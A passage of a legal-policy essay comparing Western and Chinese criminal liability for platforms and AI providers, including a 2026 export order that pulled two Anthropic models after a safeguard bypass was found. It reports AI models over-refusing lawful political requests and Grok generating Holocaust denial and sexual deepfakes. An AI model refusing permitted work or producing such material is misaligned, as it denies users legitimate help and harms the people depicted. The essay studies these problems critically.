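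In 2018, Congress made it a federal crime to own, manage or operate an online service with intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, or 25 if the operator does this for five or more people or recklessly disregards that it is contributing to sex trafficking. The law, usually called FOSTA, also amended Section 230 to remove its protection against state charges that match the federal ones and against some lawsuits by trafficking victims.

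Recklessness is a lower standard than the "clear knowledge" in Article 287-2, but under the 2018 offence it only raises the penalty for an operator who intended to promote prostitution. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot has no such intent. The offence is still in force. Wilhan Martono, who ran the escort advertising site CityXGuide, pleaded guilty under it in 2021. In 2023 a federal appeals court rejected a constitutional challenge, reading "promote or facilitate" to mean roughly the same as aiding and abetting.

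### Tornado Cash

The American case most relevant to AI models concerns Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that pools people's cryptocurrency deposits and lets them withdraw the money at a different address, so that the public record doesn't link the two. Prosecutors alleged that criminals had laundered more than a billion dollars through it, some for a North Korean hacking group.

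On 6 August 2025 a jury in New York convicted one of its founders, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, a crime that carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors relied on a part of the statute that covers money the defendant knows is linked to crime. The jury could not agree on two heavier charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to evade sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked for a retrial on the two undecided charges.

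The defence argued that nobody could change or stop the pools after their release, so Storm had no control over who used them. A company that has published its model's weights is in much the same position. Prosecutors answered that Storm's team still ran the website that most customers used to reach the pools, and profited from the business. If an AI company publishes weights and also sells an app built on them, prosecutors could make the same argument about the app, though not about the copies on other people's computers. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime, which suggests some unease about the case.

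A Dutch court had fewer reservations about holding developers criminally liable. In May 2024 it sentenced another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. It held the developers responsible for building a tool with no safeguards against laundering. Pertsev appealed.

The conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated an older mixing service called Bitcoin Fog, raised fewer questions of principle. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the appeals court upheld the conviction, and that the main issues were whether the prosecution belonged in Washington and whether the forensic evidence reliably tied Sterlingov to the service. As with the Chinese defendants who sold tools to fraudsters, arguing that the technology is neutral is little help to a defendant once the evidence links them to a service used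 heavily for crime.

### Ignoring the regulator in Britain and the EU

The British Online Safety Act of 2023 contains the closest Western counterpart to the refusal offence. It obliges social networks, search engines and similar services to reduce the risk of illegal content and to protect children. When the regulator, Ofcom, thinks a company has broken a duty, it sends a provisional notice, and the company can reply. If Ofcom is not persuaded, it issues a binding decision that may list steps to take and a deadline. It can also fine the company up to 18 million pounds or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

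A company that ignores such a decision commits a crime only if the decision concerns certain child protection duties, including those on child abuse material, and the company has no reasonable excuse. Ignoring Ofcom's requests for information, answering them falsely or destroying the records is also an offence. Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for its answer, and that manager commits an offence by failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent the company from breaking the law. These offences carry up to two years in prison. Directors and other officers can also be guilty if the company's offence results from their neglect, which is a lower standard than the intent required for China's refusal offence.

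Under British law, a company can be guilty before any child has come to harm. Chinese law does require a harmful result, but the thresholds are as low as 200 video files, so the requirement gives a large platform little protection. The more useful difference is scope. Article 286-1 covers any statutory duty to keep a network secure, while the British offences cover only a few duties that Parliament considered serious enough for a prison sentence. They would not cover an order to stop fraudulent letters, so refusing one would lead to a fine at most.

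The letter-writing app might even fall outside the Act. In November 2024 Ofcom said that the Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with one another, which leaves out many private, one-to-one services. The government promised in February 2026 to close this gap.

Ofcom has so far tended to fine providers that do not comply. In October 2025 it fined the American forum 4chan 20,000 pounds, plus a further penalty for each day of delay, for ignoring a request for information. On its face, the Online Safety Act also made ignoring the request a criminal offence.

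The EU's AI Act punishes companies that supply general-purpose models only with fines. The European Commission has been able to enforce these companies' duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the company to comply. If its evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning an EU-wide risk, it can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. A company that deliberately or negligently fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

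These powers fit model providers better than Article 286-1 does, since they cover the four demands that a regulator might make of an AI company and do not threaten engineers with prison. The systemic-risk condition also excludes everyday misuse, such as a letter about a flat, but could cover a model that helps an amateur attack a power grid. However, the Commission cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

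The European Commission must tell a company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Chinese AI companies can also appeal correction orders, but platforms in China seldom do.

### The order that switched off two AI models

An American order of June 2026 resembled a Chinese correction order much more closely than anything in British or EU law does. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

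On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. The order took effect at once. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had refused to act before the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that, according to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks described the flaw as a way to make a cyberweapon work. According to Anthropic, a tester had found a narrow trick that brought up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

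Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, warned in the letter of criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who wilfully breaks an export order can be fined up to 1 million dollars, and individuals can be imprisoned for up to 20 years. That prison term is almost seven times the maximum for China's refusal offence, and U.S. prosecutors do not have to show that any harm followed. The department can also impose civil penalties, but only after a hearing.

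Under the tests that Chinese judges apply to a correction order, the letter was clear about whom to exclude. But it gave Anthropic no time, and no way to exclude them without also cutting off its American customers, which was far more than the order required.

The legal basis was doubtful as well. Export rules cover sending controlled technology abroad and "releasing" it to a foreign national inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who types a question and gets an answer never receives the model's weights or code. The department's rules have treated cloud computing as a service outside export control. The letter covered all foreign nationals, but the rule it cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including Russia and China.

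Rozenshtein thinks the legal framework is at least plausible. The weights are clearly technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. The model's answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to build controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. But the letter restricted the models, not particular answers. Rozenshtein also points out that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export control to remote access, which it would hardly have needed if the existing rules already covered it. The doubters have the stronger argument, although no court has ruled on the question.

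Contesting such an order is hard. The U.S. Code exempts export control from most of the general statute on agency procedure, including its provisions on judicial review. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. It might also raise these points as a defendant in a criminal trial, but few executives would want to risk prosecution to do so. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export control, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

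Anthropic negotiated, while a customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, asked a court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion LegalTech dropped the case after the models came back, as its lawyers at Spencer Fane confirmed in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The order therefore kept two models from the public for more than two weeks without any judge examining it.

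Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, citing "significant progress" in its talks with the company. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic also tested older and weaker models, including three from competitors, and all of them could write the one piece of attack code at issue. This is the company's account of its own case, but if it is right, the withdrawal prevented very little, and a Chinese court that took causation seriously would struggle to link any resulting harm to a provider's refusal to comply.

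### A licence in all but name

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. In August the administration finished the "voluntary framework" that the order called for, but did not publish the text. Under the framework, the government tests the most capable models before release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

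In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that no single government step amounts to a licence, but together they do, because each company has seen what happened to Anthropic. After Anthropic's experience, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners, and it released the model widely only once officials had approved. The think tank often criticises the president, and its example of a White House that favours one political party's access to new models is hypothetical, but its account of OpenAI's decision rests on the company's own announcement. Conner accepts that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and wants Congress to grant that power openly, with public disclosure and access to the courts.

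A company could in principle decline the framework, since doing so is not a crime, but the export letter serves as a threat against companies that do. Chinese regulators use correction orders in much the same way, backed by a criminal clause they rarely need to use.

Briefings given to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) suggest that the framework covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, and that it does not clearly define either term. Excluding models with downloadable weights is odd if the aim is control, because nobody can withdraw those models after release.

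The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the Commerce Department publish its criteria for restricting a model already in use, and that Congress then put them in a statute. The article also objects that export controls normally target a defined use, such as building a weapon, but the Fable 5 order named none. A company can hardly fix the problem if it does not know which use worries the government. The same objection applies to a Chinese order to "strengthen content management".

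### OpenAI and Grok under investigation

Two investigations concern whether the company behind a chatbot can itself be a suspect. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University a year earlier. The suspect in the shooting allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources.

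Rinkerman reports in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* that, as of June 2026, Florida was still conducting the criminal investigation and had also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the first such lawsuit by a state. Rinkerman considers it unsettled whether chatbot companies have a duty to identify users with bad motives, and thinks Florida could become either a leader or an outlier.

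A conviction looks difficult. Florida treats anyone who aids or counsels a crime as a principal, but the helper must intend the crime to happen, and probably nobody at OpenAI read the conversations at the time. A computer program has no intent that a court could attribute to the company. Section 230 might also block the state's charges, unless the court treats the answers as OpenAI's own words. Chinese prosecutors would have the same difficulty proving knowledge under Article 287-2, and they could not use Article 286-1 unless OpenAI had first defied an order. The civil suit is more promising because it does not require proof that the company wanted anyone to be hurt.

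French prosecutors are investigating the social network X over a wider set of allegations. They opened their inquiry in January 2025 over the network's recommendation algorithm, and extended it to Grok, X's built-in chatbot, after Grok produced text denying the Holocaust and, at users' request, sexual pictures of real people. Investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026. The suspected offences include complicity in spreading child abuse images, violating people's rights through sexual deepfakes, and running an illegal platform as an organised group, which is also one of the accusations against Durov. Prosecutors summoned X's owner, Elon Musk, to a voluntary interview in April, but he did not attend. X denies wrongdoing and calls the inquiry political, and the allegations remain unproved.

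In France, a user who makes and publishes a sexual deepfake of a real person without consent, or a picture of child abuse, commits a crime, so prosecutors can treat X as an accomplice. They do not need to argue, as in the AlienChat and Yuyao cases, that the operator itself produced the obscene material, but they must prove that the company knew. Public complaints about Grok in January 2026 would make that easier for later pictures than for earlier ones.

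### Knowledge, orders and appeals

Western offences of knowingly helping a crime mostly require prosecutors to prove more than Article 287-2 does, or at least more than Chinese courts accepted in the bank card cases. Durov and Storm are also very different from the card sellers who make up much of the Chinese figures, since each ran a service with an enormous number of users or volume of money. Meeting the higher standard takes time. Prosecutors had still not brought Durov to trial after almost two years, and a New York jury heard weeks of evidence about Storm but agreed on only one of three charges.

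The West compares less well with China on binding orders. Britain and the EU let a company respond to the regulator before a decision binds it and appeal to a court afterwards. American export law gave Anthropic neither opportunity before the models went offline, and it carries by far the longest prison sentence of the three. The formal safeguards in China's 2019 Interpretation are weak, but it at least directs a criminal judge to consider whether the order was lawful and feasible.

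| Western rule | Chinese counterpart | State of mind | Who may order | How to contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French platform offence | Assistance offence | Knowing that plainly illegal sales take place | No order needed | Challenge the investigation, or defend at trial |
| US aiding and abetting | Joint crime; assistance offence | Intent to further the crime | No order needed | Defend at trial |
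| US offence of 2018 | Assistance offence, for prostitution only | Intent to promote or facilitate; recklessness about trafficking raises the penalty | No order needed | Defend at trial |
| UK Online Safety Act | Refusal offence | No reasonable excuse; neglect is enough for officers | Ofcom | Reply to the provisional notice, then appeal to a tribunal |
| EU AI Act | Refusal offence, but fines only | Intent or negligence | European Commission | Reply to preliminary findings, then go to the EU courts |
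| US export law | Refusal offence | Wilful violation for criminal penalties | Commerce Department | Hearing before civil penalties; very limited court review of the order itself |

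## Effects on speech and business, and the safeguards a borrowed duty would need

Western prosecutors have charged few platform operators, so there is little direct evidence of how a criminal duty affects an industry. The closest test is FOSTA, a 2018 American law that exposed platforms to new charges and lawsuits over prostitution and sex trafficking. Research on European fines and on Chinese chatbots offers some evidence on over-caution, though nobody in those studies faced prison for refusing an order.

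### The American law of 2018

Companies reacted to FOSTA before prosecutors could use it. The Senate passed the bill on 21 March 2018, and two days later the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its personal ads in the United States. Federal authorities then used older laws to seize Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex, before the president signed FOSTA on 11 April.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the results in *Sex Trafficking* (2021). It counted at least 11 federal criminal cases between 2014 and 2020 against people who controlled such platforms, but only one used the new offence. Officials said this was because the law was fairly new and prosecutors were succeeding with other statutes. A court had dismissed the only civil claim for damages.

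Many operators had moved their servers and domain names to countries where prostitution is legal, and advertisers had scattered across many sites, which made it harder for investigators to gather tips and evidence. GAO could not tell whether FOSTA or the seizure of Backpage had caused the move, because the two events came five days apart. Gretta Goodwin, a GAO director, cautioned in Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that it might be premature to call the law useless after three years.

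Zeng, Danaher and Smith (2022), in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, compared cities where people had used Backpage and Craigslist heavily with cities where they had not. The closures had no measurable effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women, probably because most advertisers quickly moved to other sites, often offshore ones.

Some evidence suggests that the law may have reduced the sale of minors. *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, an unpublished draft by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, examines prices in customers' reviews of escorts from July 2017 to December 2018. After the law passed, prices for the youngest group rose by 7% to 17% relative to those for older people, which the researchers take as a sign that fewer minors were for sale. Several of the remaining sites had also tightened their rules on minors. But the review site lists nobody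 as under 18, so the youngest group is a rough stand-in for minors, and sellers may instead have charged more because the risk had gone up.

The law's harms are just as hard to measure. Hacking//Hustling surveyed 98 sex workers online and 38 who worked mainly on the street, and concluded that the law and the loss of Backpage had harmed online workers' finances and safety. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren cites a 2022 survey in which almost 40% of sex workers reported more physical and sexual assault after the law, but adds that nobody has studied the effects nationally. People hurt by the closures were probably more likely to answer these surveys.

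The timing of Craigslist's decision is the most useful part of this evidence for criminal liability, even though nobody can tell whether the company feared prosecution or lawsuits. Federal judges read FOSTA narrowly in 2023 to avoid "grave constitutional questions", according to the Woodhull Freedom Foundation (2025), which had brought the challenge. By then the ads had been gone for five years. A company reacts to the widest plausible reading of a new crime, and judges can do little about that afterwards. Brookings, a Washington think tank, presents FOSTA in *The politics of Section 230 reform* as a cautionary tale that Congress has mostly ignored.

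A newer American law seems to have moved people elsewhere in the same way. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on notice. A week after the House of Representatives passed it, a large deepfake pornography site called MrDeepfakes closed because a service provider cut it off. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tracked three other forums for 48 weeks and used posts about other kinds of pornography to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Deepfake activity rose above the estimate on all three, although on one it had started rising before the vote.

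Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that the forums were taking anything down, so their study measures the reaction to a new law and a closure, not the effect of steady prosecution. For AI companies, the equivalent problem is a customer who loses a chatbot account and downloads a model instead.

### Lawful comments removed in Europe

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) of 2017 required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that the maximum fine for systematic failures was 50 million euros and that the EU's Digital Services Act largely replaced the law in 2024. Critics predicted that networks would delete lawful posts to be safe.

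The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that campaigns for free speech, collected 1,276,731 comments from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden for its report *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024). It checked which comments disappeared within two weeks in the summer of 2023, and legal experts then assessed the 43,497 that did.

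| | Facebook comments that disappeared | Lawful share of those | YouTube comments that disappeared | Lawful share of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.58% | 99.7% | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| France | 1.19% | 92.1% | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| Sweden | 0.46% | 94.6% | 4.07% | 94.6% |

The think tank's suggestion that fear of fines could explain why such a high share of the comments deleted in Germany were lawful is possible, but the table is weak evidence for it. In Sweden, where NetzDG did not apply, about 95% of the deleted comments were also lawful. On Facebook, French pages lost comments at twice the rate of German pages. The researchers also could not tell whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter had deleted a comment, and platforms delete plenty of lawful material, such as spam, under their own rules. Still, it does look worrying that, on average, more than half of the deleted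 comments were ordinary expressions of opinion.

In *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?* (2025), Alkiviadou, who works for the same think tank, plausibly explains how a law could cause this through short deadlines, unclear legal terms and reliance on automated filters. A correction order to an AI company could also involve all three.

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021), which keeps a list of empirical studies on over-removal, notes that some people send companies removal requests just to silence speech they dislike. A regulator's order is at least harder to fake than a private complaint.

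Germany's NetzDG threatened companies with fines but did not threaten anyone with prison. The threat of prison would presumably make companies more cautious than fines would, but the German figures do not firmly establish that even the fines made them more cautious.

### What Chinese chatbots refuse

The evidence of over-caution is much stronger for Chinese AI models. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, repeating them in up to a hundred separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five others between 0% and 2.8%. Some answers were worse than refusals, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. DeepSeek refused to give travel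 advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller, so a general difference in quality cannot fully explain the gap on sensitive ones. The Chinese model that refused least was the only one of the four released before the 2023 measures on generative AI took effect. Pan and Xu caution that this does not prove the measures caused the difference, because that model was also developed in a university setting.

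Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a tighter test on ten models. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. In English, the models refused the following shares:

| Developer | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
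| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers named Chinese cities instead, it pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models were most likely to refuse requests to help people organise, even in support of the government. But they also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify such requests, three of the four labelled this kind of criticism correctly 95% of the time, so the over-blocking was a matter of policy or training. Liu and colleagues connect it to a familiar problem with intermediaries, which block too much when they are penalised for leaving banned material up but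 not for blocking lawful material.

Counting only refusals understates the problem, because in Chinese the models often gave a heavily qualified reply or sent the user elsewhere without refusing outright. These evasions made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

There are other explanations besides fear of the regulator. The American models also refused more when a request concerned China. When Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful ones, the difference between the Chinese and American groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.243). *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, July 2026) found that commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's institutions in Chinese than in English. A model can pick up a government's view from the state media in its training data without any order to its developer.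 *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Chinese companies' models refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, but noted that some refusals only meant that a model did not know the person.

None of these studies isolates the effect of criminal liability. The regulator can also fine Chinese AI companies or shut them down, which alone gives them reason to block too much. A country that borrowed the offence and content rules as broad as China's should therefore expect similar over-blocking, even if its prosecutors never brought a case.

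### Rights objections to China's draft

Human Rights Watch accepts that the draft cybercrime law deals with real crimes, including fraud and child pornography. Its main objection is that the terms are so broad that the police could use phrases such as "disrupting online order" and "disseminating false information" to punish legitimate speech. It also objects to the monitoring duties and to a duty to help the police with decryption for broad purposes. Two of the draft's articles would also restrict legitimate security research.

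The draft's sanctions on individuals go well beyond fines. The police could blacklist people from services as basic as getting a SIM card, with no clear way off the list, and could bar offenders from leaving China for six months to three years after their punishment ends. Human Rights Watch also cites a 2018 report in which the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression opposed laws that require "proactive" monitoring or filtering, arguing that they invade privacy and are likely to amount to censorship before publication.

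The police ministry says it puts these duties on providers because they are the "first line of defence" against cybercrime. A block of articles covers the "cybercrime ecosystem", meaning the trades that supply criminals. Lei Jianbin justified the assistance offence in much the same way in 2015. This is a good argument for checking who buys SIM cards in bulk and for closing the account of a customer who writes scam letters. It gives no reason to make companies hunt for rumours, which do not need such suppliers.

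The police would also have existing content rules to draw on. *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics* summarises a 2020 rule that bans content that smears national heroes and martyrs, and rumours that disturb the economic and social order. The rule also tells platforms to resist sensational headlines and "vulgar" material. In 2018 a regulator ordered ByteDance to close a popular joke app permanently because of vulgar content. A criminal court should not rely on any test for vulgarity that an engineer could write.

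### The case for criminal duties

A large company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. Regulators fined Weibo dozens of times in 2021, evidently without stopping the violations. This argument is weaker where fines scale with revenue, as in Britain and the EU. A two-person firm with no assets can ignore a fine of any size and start again under a new name.

Managers also respond to personal risk, perhaps faster than companies respond to fines. In 2022 Germany fined Telegram 5.125 million euros because it had no proper channel for complaints and no legal agent in the country. In 2024 Telegram changed its policy on handing over user data within about a month of the arrest in France of its chief executive, Pavel Durov. The German and French complaints concerned different duties, and one case proves little, but a second fine of that size would probably not have changed the policy so quickly.

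The correction order solves part of the problem that FOSTA created. Craigslist had to guess what the new crime covered, so it closed a whole section to be safe. A company that can be guilty only after a written order has less need to guess, provided the order is precise.

### The case against

The Chinese experience suggests that the value of a threat of prosecution depends on the rules behind it. If an order can cover anything a regulator calls harmful, a company has every reason to obey without asking whether the order was lawful. Chinese platforms seldom appeal, and Anthropic did not challenge the Commerce Department's letter in court either.

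A cautious company may also withdraw a useful service, a loss that enforcement statistics do not record. Craigslist withdrew its personal ads, which many people had used only to find a date. LinkedIn closed its social network in China in 2021, citing a "challenging operating environment and greater compliance requirements". ByteDance and Alibaba did much the same with their chatbots' companion features.

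Small developers would feel the pressure most. A big company can pay for reviewers and lawyers, and it can support its executives if a regulator contacts them. Since nobody can recall published weights, the threat of prison for failing to fix a model would mainly persuade small developers not to publish them. Those who still published would probably make their models more cautious than necessary. Liu and colleagues point out that restrictions built into the weights are in every copy, so they would also affect users in other countries.

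A legislature with independent courts could largely avoid vague rules and unchallenged orders. Withdrawal by providers and the burden on small developers are harder to avoid, and they are a good reason to keep any such offence very narrow.

### Rebuilding the refusal offence

A country whose courts can overrule a regulator could keep the basic sequence of Article 286-1, in which a company breaks a duty, receives an order, refuses to comply and causes harm. Published proposals cover parts of the redesign, including Cheng's four separate findings, Panattoni's liability for reckless companies and Conner's call for Congress to grant restriction powers openly. No country has tried the combination on AI companies, so how it would work can only be inferred.

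A legislature should first narrow the list of harms. It should drop the open-ended last item in Article 286-1, "other serious circumstances", and the large-scale spread of "illegal information", because the latter makes the crime as wide as a country's content rules. Child abuse material, which Britain chose, is a sensible core. Specific help with mass-casualty weapons or with attacks on power and water systems might also belong. Fraud probably does not, despite the damage it does, because it can seldom be recognized from the text alone. Revenue-based fines suit it better.

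With a list this short, prosecutors could perhaps do without proof of harm. They should not have to wait for somebody to use a weapon recipe before charging a company that deliberately refused to block it. If the list were any longer, proof of harm should still be required, and the test should be how serious the harm is, because a busy chatbot would pass any fixed count within days.

The order itself should have to state its legal basis, its reasons, its precise target and how to appeal, much as Article 9 of the Digital Services Act requires. An order against a model should identify the version and the prompts that show the fault, as Xiong suggests for copyright cases. The Atlantic Council proposes that the Commerce Department publish its criteria for restricting a model. Published criteria would help here too, because a company could check an order against them.

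An appeal only helps if it comes in time, so a company should be able to ask a judge to suspend an order before its deadline passes. In an emergency, the regulator could act first, but the order should lapse after a week or two unless a judge confirms it. Under this rule, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic would have needed a judge's approval to last as long as it did.

A criminal court should also acquit if the order was unlawful, even if the company never appealed it, because a small developer may not have been able to afford an appeal. Some companies would then risk ignoring orders they thought were unlawful, but that seems tolerable because any company that was wrong would be guilty.

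The old orders in the Yuante case suggest that an order should also expire, though Cheng does not propose this. An AI model can change a lot in six months, and a regulator who still sees the fault can issue another order.

Chinese judges merely weigh whether a provider was able to comply. A country that borrows the duty should require prosecutors to prove that ability beyond reasonable doubt, with help from a court-appointed expert. Any order to comply should list specific steps, such as installing and testing a filter.

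"Able" also needs a definition. Any company that hosts its model can obey any order by switching the service off, which is in effect what Anthropic did. If that counted as being able to comply, the test would protect none of them. A company should count as able only if it could have complied while still serving its lawful users. A regulator who wants the whole service closed should have to ask for that openly and justify it to a judge. A company that publishes its model's weights could be criminally liable only for what it still controls, such as its download page and its next version.

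A named officer of the company should be answerable. Chinese rules already require news services, including social networks that carry news, to have an editor-in-chief with ultimate responsibility for content, but this is a bad model for a criminal offence because it makes one person answer for whatever appears. The British rule, under which a senior manager has to take all reasonable steps, is a much better model. The regulator should deliver its order to the named officer personally, which would have settled whether Li at Yuante had ever read the orders against the company.

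The officer must also have the power to carry out the order, as Cheng would require. An officer who asked in writing for the necessary staff and was overruled should therefore not be guilty, though the people who overruled the request might be. Panattoni would rather punish the company than its employees, which seems right for recklessness. But when a company deliberately refuses to obey a lawful order about child abuse images, it is hard to object to a prison sentence for the person who made that decision.

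Finally, a company that took the ordered steps by the deadline should have a complete defence to the refusal offence, even if some misuse continued. Flags from its own detector should not count as proof that it knew of a particular crime.

If the law protected companies only for removing material, they would tend to remove too much. The good-faith clause in Section 230 protects only removal, but this does little harm because the law rarely punishes a host for leaving material up. It would do more harm under a criminal duty. The law should therefore also protect a company that keeps lawful material available in good faith, and users should have a quick way to challenge the closure of their accounts. Companies under an order could report how many requests they refuse or evade before and after it. Evasions should be included because many of the Chinese models' political answers were evasive.

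A legislature would have to start collecting such figures before it created the offence. GAO had to report on FOSTA three years after it became law, and could not say what effect the law had had.
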